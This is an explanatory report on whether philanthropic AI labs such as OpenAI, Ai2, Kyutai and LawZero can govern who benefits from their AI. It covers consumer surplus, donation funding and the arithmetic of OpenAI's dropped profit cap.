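# Whether philanthropic AI labs can govern who benefits from their AI, and when public governance becomes necessary

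## What does it mean for an AI lab to govern who benefits?

Some of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence began as charities or adopted a public purpose alongside profit from the start. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) recounts how they gave a charitable trust power over the company. Both companies sell products, but they also commit to steering the gains toward people other than their owners, largely under rules they write themselves.

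How long a philanthropic lab can govern who benefits from its AI, and when public authorities should take over, depends a good deal on what "benefit" means. A lab can share one kind of benefit generously while keeping the others to itself.

### Four things a lab can share

A lab can distribute its profits or shares that carry a claim on them. It can offer access to its models, free or for a price. It can share knowledge by publishing research papers, the discoveries its models help make, and the models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. It can also give other people a say in what it builds, whom it serves and which uses it forbids.

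Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) made similar distinctions in *Democratising AI*. They found that AI companies used "democratisation" to mean wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits or wider participation in governance, often without noticing that these can conflict. For example, if the public wants a dangerous model restricted, giving it a say in governance means fewer people can use the model. They therefore put governance above the other three, since wider access may do good or harm and the people who will live with the result should judge which.

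Their example was a tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and someone could use it to find new toxins. So a lab might limit the tool to selected users while the medicines go to anyone who needs them.

OpenAI now sells something close to this. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery, which OpenAI at first offered only to approved business customers in the United States. Since September 2026, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply. Suppose a drug company uses the model to find a compound that becomes a medicine.

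OpenAI gives access to the drug company and to similar companies that pass its review and pay. Some university scientists get access without paying the full price, through sponsored places that OpenAI announced in October in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. Everyone else can use a free add-on that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. A patient with the disease gets nothing directly, and probably would not know how to use the model.

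The drug company makes its money through sales and OpenAI through fees, though OpenAI may want more than fees. OpenAI's finance chief wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that licensing, intellectual property agreements and prices tied to results would let the company share in the value created in fields such as drug discovery. The next month, chief executive Sam Altman raised the idea of covering a drug company's AI costs in return for a royalty, but said OpenAI had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). A royalty would enrich OpenAI's shareholders, including the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that oversees the business, so part of the money could go to grants.

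Knowledge is harder to trace. The drug company would normally patent the compound and keep its failed experiments private, while a university lab would be more likely to publish. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, OpenAI's Kevin Weil has said that the company will not claim a share of what individual users and scientists discover, and that Friar meant deals with large organisations. His statement does not address what anyone will share with the public. Even free publication may not be enough. The United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) distinguishes "open", which describes a licence, from "public good", which describes who actually benefits.

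OpenAI has kept the decision about who gets access. Under the procedure in its *Request access*, an applicant must show legitimate research "with clear public benefit", sound internal oversight and tight security, and a member of OpenAI's team reviews the request. These are sensible tests for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. But OpenAI both wrote and applies them, and the procedure includes no step at which patients or health authorities weigh in on what counts as a public benefit.

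The biggest gain in the story, better health, is not on this list of what OpenAI hands out. Patients get it only through the drug company, and how much they benefit depends on the drug's price.

### Why sharing profits differs from sharing benefits

Economists call the patient's gain consumer surplus, which is the most a person would pay for something minus what they actually pay. Someone who would pay $500 for a treatment and gets it for $100 has a surplus of $400, which doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. This surplus can be much larger than what the inventor earns. Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, estimated that the makers of the HIV/AIDS drugs introduced from the late 1980s onwards captured only 5% of the total value those drugs created. By that estimate, the makers could have given away their entire gain and redistributed only a twentieth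 of the benefit.

Something similar seems to hold for chatbots. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They offered each person one randomly chosen sum, between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. From the answers they fitted a curve showing what share of users would turn down each sum, and the area under that curve, up to $500, gave the average value of a month's access: $124.50. The yearly total follows by multiplication:

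$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the estimate had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The recent growth came from new users, since the value each person put on the tools had fallen slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this with $14.2 billion, an estimate of what consumers worldwide paid the main AI companies in 2025. The comparison may make the companies look too generous, because the estimate comes from a forecast made in mid-2025. Friar put OpenAI's revenue alone at an annual rate of more than $20 billion by the end of that year, although her number includes sales to businesses. Even so, American users' surplus would be around eight times as large. The surplus estimate may be too high, because people were answering a hypothetical question and the survey left out side effects such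 as lost expertise or compulsive use. But 12% of respondents refused even $500, so the true average could also be higher.

If these numbers are even roughly right, a lab's decisions about prices, free tiers and availability affect far more value than its decisions about profits. A company that kept a good model free but gave nothing to charity might do more for its users than one that charged high prices and donated all its profits.

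Profits are smaller than consumer surplus, but they still matter because someone can collect them and send them elsewhere. Consumer surplus stays with the people who use the product, and mostly with heavy users. The median user in the March survey valued a month's access at only about $11, less than a tenth of the average. Someone who never uses AI gets none of this surplus, and other people's surplus does not replace the income of a translator who has lost work to a chatbot. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) relies on a similar idea, that gains can support broad transfers only when they are visible, durable and open to a public claim.

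The split of benefits between users and the company also changes, and a lab that sets its own prices governs that split. Friar's stated principle is that OpenAI's business should grow with the value its models deliver, and tying prices to results is one way to turn users' surplus into revenue.

### Legal forms, and the case for a ban on payouts

A nonprofit may earn money, pay its employees well and run a surplus, but it may not distribute that surplus to owners or insiders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which is a weaker duty than putting that purpose first. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, a critique of OpenAI's restructuring plans in Tech Policy Press, noted that OpenAI's governing documents then ranked its charitable mission above any duty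 to make a profit, and argued that the new corporation's charter should explicitly state the same priority.

This report uses "philanthropic lab" loosely to mean an AI developer that is a charity, answers to a charity, or has bound itself to use part of its gains for the public. OpenAI fits because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can replace them at any time (OpenAI, *Our structure*). In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion and said they would pay for its philanthropy. Anthropic fits less well because it is a benefit corporation whose trustees elect directors but own no economic share.

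The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation in 1980 for why people might trust an organisation more if it cannot pay its owners. Hwang and Lund restate his theory before disputing it. Hansmann started from purchases that buyers cannot judge. A patient in an emergency cannot compare hospitals, and parents can hardly tell how good a college education is until long after they have paid for it. Hansmann called this problem "contract failure" because an ordinary contract protects such buyers badly. A seller with shareholders could quietly cut quality and pay out the savings. If the law forbids the payout, the seller loses most of the reward for cheating, so the buyer has a reason to prefer a nonprofit.

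Hwang and Lund doubt that this explains much of what nonprofits do today. Foundations control Carlsberg, which brews beer, and IKEA, which sells furniture, and customers can judge both products well. They argue that a specific and sincere purpose partly fills the role shareholders play elsewhere by giving managers a direction, motivating staff, and giving outsiders a standard to hold the organisation to.

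For AI labs Hansmann's theory seems to me-

sh with one half of the problem and miss the other. Users can mostly tell whether a chatbot helps them. They cannot tell whether the lab is keeping a promise to humanity at large, and most of humanity has bought nothing from it and has no contract at all. That is contract failure in an extreme form. Yet the ban on payouts covers only the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group has investors who may profit, and the company has already dropped the profit cap, a ceiling on each investor's return that once carried part of the ban into the business. The ban also stops insiders from pocketing a surplus without telling them who should have it.

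### What OpenAI promises in its Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in 2018 and still keeps it on its website. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", the company commits to use any influence it gains over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all". AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also commits to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It states that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could stand in the way of broad benefit.

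OpenAI doesn't specify any recipients, shares, amounts or dates in this text. It could satisfy the wording by giving everyone a free chatbot and investors all the profits, or by charging high prices for its models and making large payments to poor countries. It is slightly more specific about sharing knowledge. It promises "public goods" and mentions publishing most of its research, but warns that safety and security concerns will reduce publication. It offers to cooperate with other institutions but doesn't give any outsider a vote.

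In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". This earlier goal was more demanding than distributing benefits "broadly", which requires only that many people get something. An even distribution also depends on the size of each person's share, which one could at least try to measure.

The Charter has some legal weight. Delaware's attorney general accepted the 2025 restructuring on the condition that OpenAI Group use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But an official who wanted to enforce the passage on benefits would struggle to define a breach.

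### What it takes to last

To keep governing who benefits from its AI, a lab needs enough money to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Without them, it soon has little to distribute. Friar reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, and that securing more requires commitments years in advance. Whoever funds this capacity will usually want something in return.

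So the lab's rules also have to hold under pressure, especially when they become expensive to keep. An organisation's survival is weak evidence that its rules have held. Hwang and Lund cite research in which about 0.9% of for-profit American hospitals closed each year, compared with about 0.2% of nonprofit ones, but a hospital can stay open and still change whom it treats. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Its current principles are designed to allow revision. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists adaptability among them and promises to be transparent about when, how and why they change.

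A lab also needs the acceptance of the people affected, which good intentions cannot replace. Researchers at the United Nations University reject the idea that whatever benefits the public in one country will benefit it everywhere, so a lab in San Francisco can sincerely want to help humanity and still be wrong about what would help people in Kenya. Altman partly concedes this, writing that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and "not just" from AI labs, and that governments may need to consider new economic models.

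Public governance, in which public authorities make or supervise these decisions, takes four forms:

- **Charity supervision:** an attorney general, the state law officer who represents a charity's beneficiaries (in OpenAI's case, by Delaware's reading, "all of humanity"), holds a nonprofit to its purpose.
- **Regulation:** lawmakers and agencies set conditions on how companies build, release and sell models, whatever the companies' legal form.
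- **Taxation:** the state takes part of the gains and spends it through the public budget.
- **Ownership:** the state holds shares or other assets itself, for instance through a public wealth fund, and uses the returns for citizens or public services.

Taxation and ownership mainly affect who gets the money, though an owner with votes also gets a say in how the lab is run. Regulation can affect who gets access and sometimes, by requiring disclosure, who gets knowledge. Charity supervision can affect all four kinds of benefit, but only at a lab that has a charity in its structure, and only as far as the charity's stated purpose is clear enough to enforce.

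## Can an AI lab stay at the frontier on donations?

OpenAI tried to fund frontier research with donations in its first years. At its launch in December 2015, it announced that Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and several other backers had committed a total of $1 billion, and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Its federal tax filings record $133.2 million in donations from then through 2021, about 13% of the $1 billion. Most of that arrived before OpenAI opened a for-profit arm in 2019, and YC Research, one of the named backers, gave nothing.

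Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is a little under 30% of the total through 2021, but the charity depended on him much more heavily at first. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces co-founder Greg Brockman's notes on a late 2017 conversation in which Musk complained that he was supplying 70% of the cash and that other people named on the website hadn't contributed.

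### Why OpenAI's founders wanted investors

Labs needed more money because researchers had changed how they used computers. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces a June 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, explained the change. In the past, a large cluster let a lab run more experiments but did little to speed up any one of them, so a university group could still compete with Google. Then researchers learned to use hundreds of processors for a single experiment. Sutskever thought this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly.

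OpenAI's early computing costs were modest. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, to 5,000. He estimated that they would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and saw reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. In his notes from that autumn, Brockman wrote that the lab would need at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not yet speed up the work.

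In 2018, OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in donations and got slightly less than $50 million, according to Altman's testimony this year, reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Brockman had told Musk that January that the people he was meeting had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. By December, Musk thought even several hundred million dollars would be too little: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit company with a profit cap.

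Much of this record comes from documents that OpenAI chose to publish while Musk was suing it, and it doesn't quite show that donations had run out. Altman testified that OpenAI had very little cash in reserve after Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. Yet in December 2018 he told Musk that it had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Brockman also ranked a public benefit corporation above a well-funded nonprofit in his notes, before the 2018 fundraising had tested what donors would give. Donations could probably have kept a good research lab going, but nobody was offering the billions that OpenAI's leaders thought they would need.

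### Frontier spending beside American charity

Those leaders were right that costs would rise. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Even $100 million would have used up three quarters of the donations OpenAI received through 2021, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Training is only part of the expense, because labs also need data centres to serve their users. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together:

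$220bn + $205bn + $170bn + $145bn = $740bn a year

$740bn ÷ 365 ≈ $2.03bn a day

Americans and their institutions gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, a record before inflation, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*. Foundations supplied 19% of it, as The NonProfit Times' *Giving USA* notes, and companies $44 billion, according to Fortune (2026). KBSI's *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* adds up the very largest gifts, those of $600 million or more. The Gates Foundation, one of the world's biggest grant-makers, budgeted $9 billion for 2026. Dividing each sum by $2.03 billion gives the time it would cover the four companies' spending:

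| Money | Amount | Would last |
|---|---|---|
| All US charitable giving, 2025 | $617.2bn | 304 days |
| Giving by US foundations, 2025 | about $117bn | 58 days |
| Giving by US companies, 2025 | $44bn | 22 days |
| All US gifts of $600 million or more, 2025 | $19.2bn | 9 days |
| Gates Foundation budget, 2026 | $9bn | 4 days |

The comparison is partly unfair to donors, because capital spending includes warehouses and computers that the companies rent out to others, and no single lab needs $740 billion. A narrower test is whether donations could replace what OpenAI's customers pay it, which is more than $20 billion a year. Donors would have had to give OpenAI more than all the American gifts of $600 million and up combined. They would have to do so every year, and those gifts already have recipients.

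A few billionaires could perhaps fund a frontier lab for some years, but the lab would depend on their goodwill. OpenAI's founders found that dependence uncomfortable even at a much smaller scale. When talks over a new structure broke down in September 2017, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had made "a firm commitment to stay".

### Four labs that stayed nonprofit

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had a steadier patron. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, and his estate continued to fund it after his death. Its spending rose from $43.6 million in 2021 to $145.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, and contributions made up 99% of its 2024 revenue of $205.8 million. Its best-known product is Olmo, a family of language models. Ai2 releases their weights, training data and intermediate checkpoints,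 which are copies saved partway through training.

In March 2026, Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left to work on larger models. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to weigh whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money. Microsoft soon hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two leading researchers, one of whom had co-led Olmo.

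Ai2's funding was changing too. Most of it now comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to set up. People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its overall annual grant with proposal-based funding, and that it would favour practical applications over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said Ai2's work and mission "remain the same". The fund's entire endowment would cover the four companies' spending for about a day and a half, so it could hardly have paid for Ai2 to compete at the frontier anyway.

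Ai2 still builds models. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, and the chipmaker Nvidia are backing a five-year, $152 million project to make open models for scientists, which is about $30 million a year. Ai2 released a new version of its training software for large models in October 2026. In November, it announced climate models it is developing with money from Google's charitable arm.

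EleutherAI works on a far smaller scale. It began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, and became a nonprofit in 2023 with support from donors including the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI. Once companies began releasing their own large models, EleutherAI put more of its effort into datasets, testing tools and research on how models work. In 2025 it and its partners released *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. Developers can train a model on it without copying books and articles whose owners never gave permission.

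Kyutai, a nonprofit lab in Paris, started in 2023 with €100 million each from the telecoms group iliad and the shipping group CMA CGM, plus funding from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's foundation. CMA CGM said nearly €300 million had already been invested at the launch, but Paquette (2026), in *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif*, says €300 million was promised for the period to 2027. The lab has about 30 researchers and publishes open-source work, much of it on speech.

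In December 2025 some of Kyutai's researchers launched a voice company, Gradium, with $70 million from investors. Sifted's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt backs voice AI startup Gradium* (2025) reports that these included Schmidt and the billionaires behind iliad and CMA CGM, Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé. All three had funded the lab as donors and now owned part of a business that grew out of it. In September 2026 the lab itself set up Kyutai Transfer to market its technology to companies, according to Musset's *Kyutai, le laboratoire d'IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial* (2026). Kyutai can still publish its research, but its researchers now have a reason to hold back ideas they can sell.

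LawZero has gone to governments instead. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). LawZero says a later grant from the Gates Foundation took the total above $35 million. LawZero is building "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that could check what other AI systems are about to do.

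Then in September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (LawZero, 2026), about six times everything it had raised from donors. The money will pay for a Berlin office and computing capacity in Canada. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from "market and government pressures", according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Canada's AI minister welcomed the investment as a way to build safe AI "on Canadian terms". These two aims may never conflict, but if they do, LawZero will be in dispute with the source of most of its money.

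### Does a philanthropic lab need to be at the frontier?

Philanthropic labs may not need to keep up with the frontier, because open models, data and safety research spread benefits too. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo until leaving Ai2 this year, makes a good case for this in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He concedes that Ai2's models were far from the frontier, even for their size, but thinks their value is as research infrastructure. When a lab publishes its whole training recipe, other scientists can change one step and see how the model changes, and Lambert has met many graduate students doing this with Olmo. His team also coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", for training a model on problems whose answers a program can check. He expects medium-sized open models to beat frontier models on price at particular tasks.

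Ai2 counted more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets between spring 2024 and August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Open AI research and independent AI publishing*. Download counts are weak evidence of benefit because one user or automated system can download the same file many times. The research that open models make possible is better evidence. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering made the models much harder to teach this material afterwards and did not reduce their general abilities. Any developer can use the method, including one at the frontier.

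But a lab behind the frontier finds it harder to stay useful as the gap grows. Lambert writes that fully open recipes for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a capable assistant, are "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further back. In *What's next for Ai2* (2026), Peter Clark, Ai2's interim chief executive, said its projects show a lab can be open "and still operate at the frontier". Lambert's account seems more believable, given what Hilf said about costs and where Ai2's researchers went. If he is right, experiments on open models will reveal less and less about the models most people use. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems, which outsiders can study only with the owner's permission.

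A nonprofit behind the frontier can therefore add to public knowledge, train researchers, and advise policymakers without having a product to sell. It can also serve people whom companies neglect. A hospital could use Ai2's AutoDiscovery, which looks for surprising patterns in data, and check the code behind each result. But Ai2 cannot make OpenAI's biology model cheaper or open it to a scientist whose application OpenAI has refused. It also has no claim on a company's profits, even when the company earns them using methods that Ai2 gave away.

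LawZero's plan has the same limit. Even if Scientist AI works perfectly, it can check companies' AI systems only if those companies agree to install it or a government requires them to.

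## How was OpenAI's profit cap meant to share AI wealth, and why was it dropped?

When donations fell short, OpenAI's founders looked for a way to take investors' money without promising them all the gains. In March 2019 they moved most of the staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which could pay investors and employees up to a limit. Everything beyond the limit would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said in its announcement, *OpenAI LP*, that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

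OpenAI's profit cap was designed for the unlikely case that the company built AGI and earned many trillions of dollars. Most of the money would then go to the nonprofit, which could spend it on people other than investors and employees. If OpenAI became an ordinary profitable software company, investors and employees would keep nearly all the profit.

### The order of payment

OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor in advance, set as a multiple of the sum invested. For the first round the multiple was 100, because OpenAI thought those investors were taking the largest risk. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. It also reported worries that OpenAI might end up no different from other AI start-ups.

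OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples as the risk fell. According to Fortune (2019), Microsoft, which became a partner in July 2019, was not in the 100-times round. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. So the 100-times cap covered only the earliest investment, which was probably a small part of what OpenAI went on to raise.

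Microsoft's terms are known only from press reports and court documents. Fahrutdinov writes in Oninvest, citing Bloomberg's report on US court documents, that Microsoft invested about $13 billion from 2019 onwards and originally aimed to get $92 billion back. That is about seven times its investment, which fits Altman's remark, although Fahrutdinov describes the $92 billion as an aim, not a ceiling. Microsoft was entitled to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment and 49% after that, according to M.G. Siegler in his newsletter Spyglass.

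Putting these pieces together gives roughly this sequence:

1. The earliest investors and employees receive profits, up to their caps.
2. Microsoft recovers its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft keeps taking a share of profits until it reaches its own cap.
4. The nonprofit receives whatever remains.

Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* gives this sequence, but it can't be exactly right. Microsoft could hardly collect 75% of the profits while earlier investors were collecting all of them, so some payments must have overlapped. OpenAI has not published the full terms.

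Under the 2019 design, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote on payouts. Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter came before their returns. But OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

### When a cap beats ordinary shares

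In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of them. A simple formula shows what difference this makes. Let V be the total that OpenAI ever pays out, K the sum invested, m the cap multiple and s the nonprofit's share of the stock. Then the nonprofit receives:

With the cap: max(0, V − mK)

With shares: sV

The first line means that investors take everything up to mK and the nonprofit takes the rest, or nothing if there is no rest. The two arrangements pay the same when V − mK = sV, which gives:

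V = mK ÷ (1 − s)

If investors put in $10 billion (K), their returns are capped at 100 times that amount (m), and the nonprofit's shareholding is 26% (s), investors can receive up to $1 trillion under the cap. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap and $260 billion from the shares. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the shares. The nonprofit gets the same amount either way when the total payout is $1 trillion ÷ 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion.

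The cap worked like a 100% tax on payouts above a threshold, while the nonprofit's shares work like a flat 26% tax on all payouts. A windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to give away a rising share of extraordinary profits, falls somewhere between the two. The shares give the nonprofit more if OpenAI does fairly well, but the cap would give it far more if profits were extremely large, which is the situation the cap was designed for.

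These inputs are too simple, because most of OpenAI's investors had caps well below 100 and together put in far more than $10 billion. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, puts the total raised by June 2026 at $185.9 billion. That includes a $122 billion round raised after OpenAI dropped the cap, so about $64 billion came in earlier. The table applies a multiple of seven, from Microsoft's target, and a multiple of nine, the highest single digit. The last row shows the result if the $122 billion had also come in under a seven-times cap.

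| Invested | Cap | Investors' maximum | Break-even with 26% of shares | Nonprofit's payout if V = $1tn | Nonprofit's payout if V = $10tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 100× | $1tn | $1.35tn | $0 | $9tn |
| $64bn | 7× | $448bn | $605bn | $552bn | $9.55tn |
| $64bn | 9× | $576bn | $778bn | $424bn | $9.42tn |
| $186bn | 7× | $1.30tn | $1.76tn | $0 | $8.70tn |

With 26% of the shares, the nonprofit would receive $260 billion and $2.6 trillion in the last two columns.

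The break-even points in the second and third rows are below the $852 billion that investors thought OpenAI was worth in June 2026. The total payouts investors expect are higher than that valuation, because they discount money that will take years to arrive. If the caps really were in single digits, OpenAI only had to do about as well as its investors already expected, not dominate the world economy, for the cap to be the better deal for the nonprofit.

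The formula leaves out employees' stakes, which were also capped and would raise every threshold in the table. It also leaves out the roughly 2% of the old company that the nonprofit seems to have held, which would have given it something even below the cap. Nor does it account for possible reductions in the Foundation's 26% stake. Investors in the $122 billion round bought about 14% of a company worth $852 billion, which would cut a 26% stake to about 22% unless the Foundation bought more shares.

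The timing of payments matters most, because under the cap the nonprofit would be paid only after investors, who might have needed decades to collect their money. OpenAI had no profits to distribute in 2025. Leaked accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The Financial Times verified the documents, according to Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million, after almost six years with a cap.

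### A cap that grew by 20% a year

OpenAI had reportedly weakened the cap before removing it. The forum post credits The Information and The Economist with the news that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Starting from 100 in 2025, five rises give:

100 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 249 times by 2030

It would pass 600 times by 2035 and 1,500 times by 2040.

There is a reasonable case for some increase in the cap, because a fixed multiple becomes a worse deal the longer investors wait. Making 100 times their money is a return of 58% a year over ten years, but under 17% over thirty. A rise of a few percent a year would compensate them for the delay. But very few companies grow by 20% a year for decades, and an investment that grows more slowly than its cap never reaches it.

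Suppose that in 2025 an investor's stake is worth 50 times what it cost. If it grows by 20% a year, it will stay at half the cap. If it grows by 15%, it will fall further behind each year. Even at a steady 30% a year, it would take almost nine years to reach the cap.

In the example with $10 billion invested, the cap on investors' returns would rise from $1 trillion in 2025 to $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $15.4 trillion in 2040. If OpenAI's $10 trillion arrived only in 2040, the nonprofit would get none of it, instead of the $9 trillion it would have received under the fixed cap.

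It isn't clear whether the 20% rise applied to every investor or only to those with the 100-times cap. A seven-times cap growing at the same rate would reach about 17 times by 2030, and returns from a successful company might still exceed that. If the rise applied to everyone, the nonprofit had already lost much of its claim on the largest profits, so it gave up less in 2025 than the original announcement suggests.

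### Why OpenAI dropped it

Fortune (2024) reported that by the end of 2024 the capped structure was making it harder for OpenAI to raise more money. Altman gave a different reason in a May 2025 letter to employees, quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. He wrote that the structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many good AGI companies. He said OpenAI would move to a normal structure in which everyone had stock.

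Altman's reasoning has some force. If one company controlled AGI, it could charge almost anything, and its profits might run to many trillions. If several companies sell similar models, competition pushes prices down and most of the gain goes to users as consumer surplus. OpenAI might then never earn enough to exceed the caps, and the nonprofit would receive nothing from its claim on profits above them. Ordinary shares have value even if OpenAI is only one of several successful companies. When the restructuring closed, Taylor similarly wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives".

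Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, replied that if OpenAI no longer expected such profits, the caps should not have bothered anyone. Investors had reportedly pushed to remove the caps, which suggests they saw a real chance of reaching them. Olson (2025), in *Is it a non-profit or for-profit?*, also thought investors might be the most pleased.

This reply is incomplete because investors could dislike the structure for reasons other than the limit itself. When every investor has a different cap, no two stakes are alike, which makes them hard to sell on a stock exchange. But OpenAI could have solved that by giving everyone the same cap, and the numbers for Microsoft support Obsolete's argument. OpenAI announced that the restructuring gave Microsoft about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. If the $92 billion target was also Microsoft's ceiling, ordinary shares were better for Microsoft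 once OpenAI was worth more than about $340 billion ($92 billion ÷ 0.27). OpenAI was already worth about $500 billion, even though it had plenty of competitors.

How much the nonprofit gave up depends on how likely the extreme outcomes are. Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out either $500 billion or $10 trillion, with $10 billion invested and a fixed 100-times cap, as in the first example. At $500 billion, the cap gives the nonprofit nothing, while the shares give it $130 billion. But the cap is worth more on average if the chance of the $10 trillion outcome is above about 2%. Someone who thinks AGI is coming and that OpenAI may lead will put the chance well above that, though someone who expects close competition may not.

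An average also doesn't measure how much good the money would do. A charity can probably do more good with its first $100 billion than with its ninth trillion, and money today could pay for medical research that people need now. But if one company does earn $10 trillion from AI, many people may have lost their wages to AI, and a large fund for everyone else would matter most then.

OpenAI also had a more pressing reason to drop the cap than the one Altman gave. Investors in its last two funding rounds before May 2025 had reportedly gained the right to reclaim their money if OpenAI did not remove the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. Obsolete put the total at $26.6 billion, plus interest. That is about twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and the company was losing money, so it could hardly have repaid these investors without finding new ones.

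OpenAI then announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, which seemed to break the condition. Obsolete predicted that investors would let the company keep their money if it ended the caps. The caps did end, but no public document shows that investors made this bargain. If they did, they dropped their demand about control in exchange for uncapped profits.

The restructuring made it easier to raise capital. According to Fortune (2025), the new agreement with Microsoft lifted a 2019 restriction on fundraising. The $122 billion round followed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidential papers in June 2026 for a possible stock market listing.

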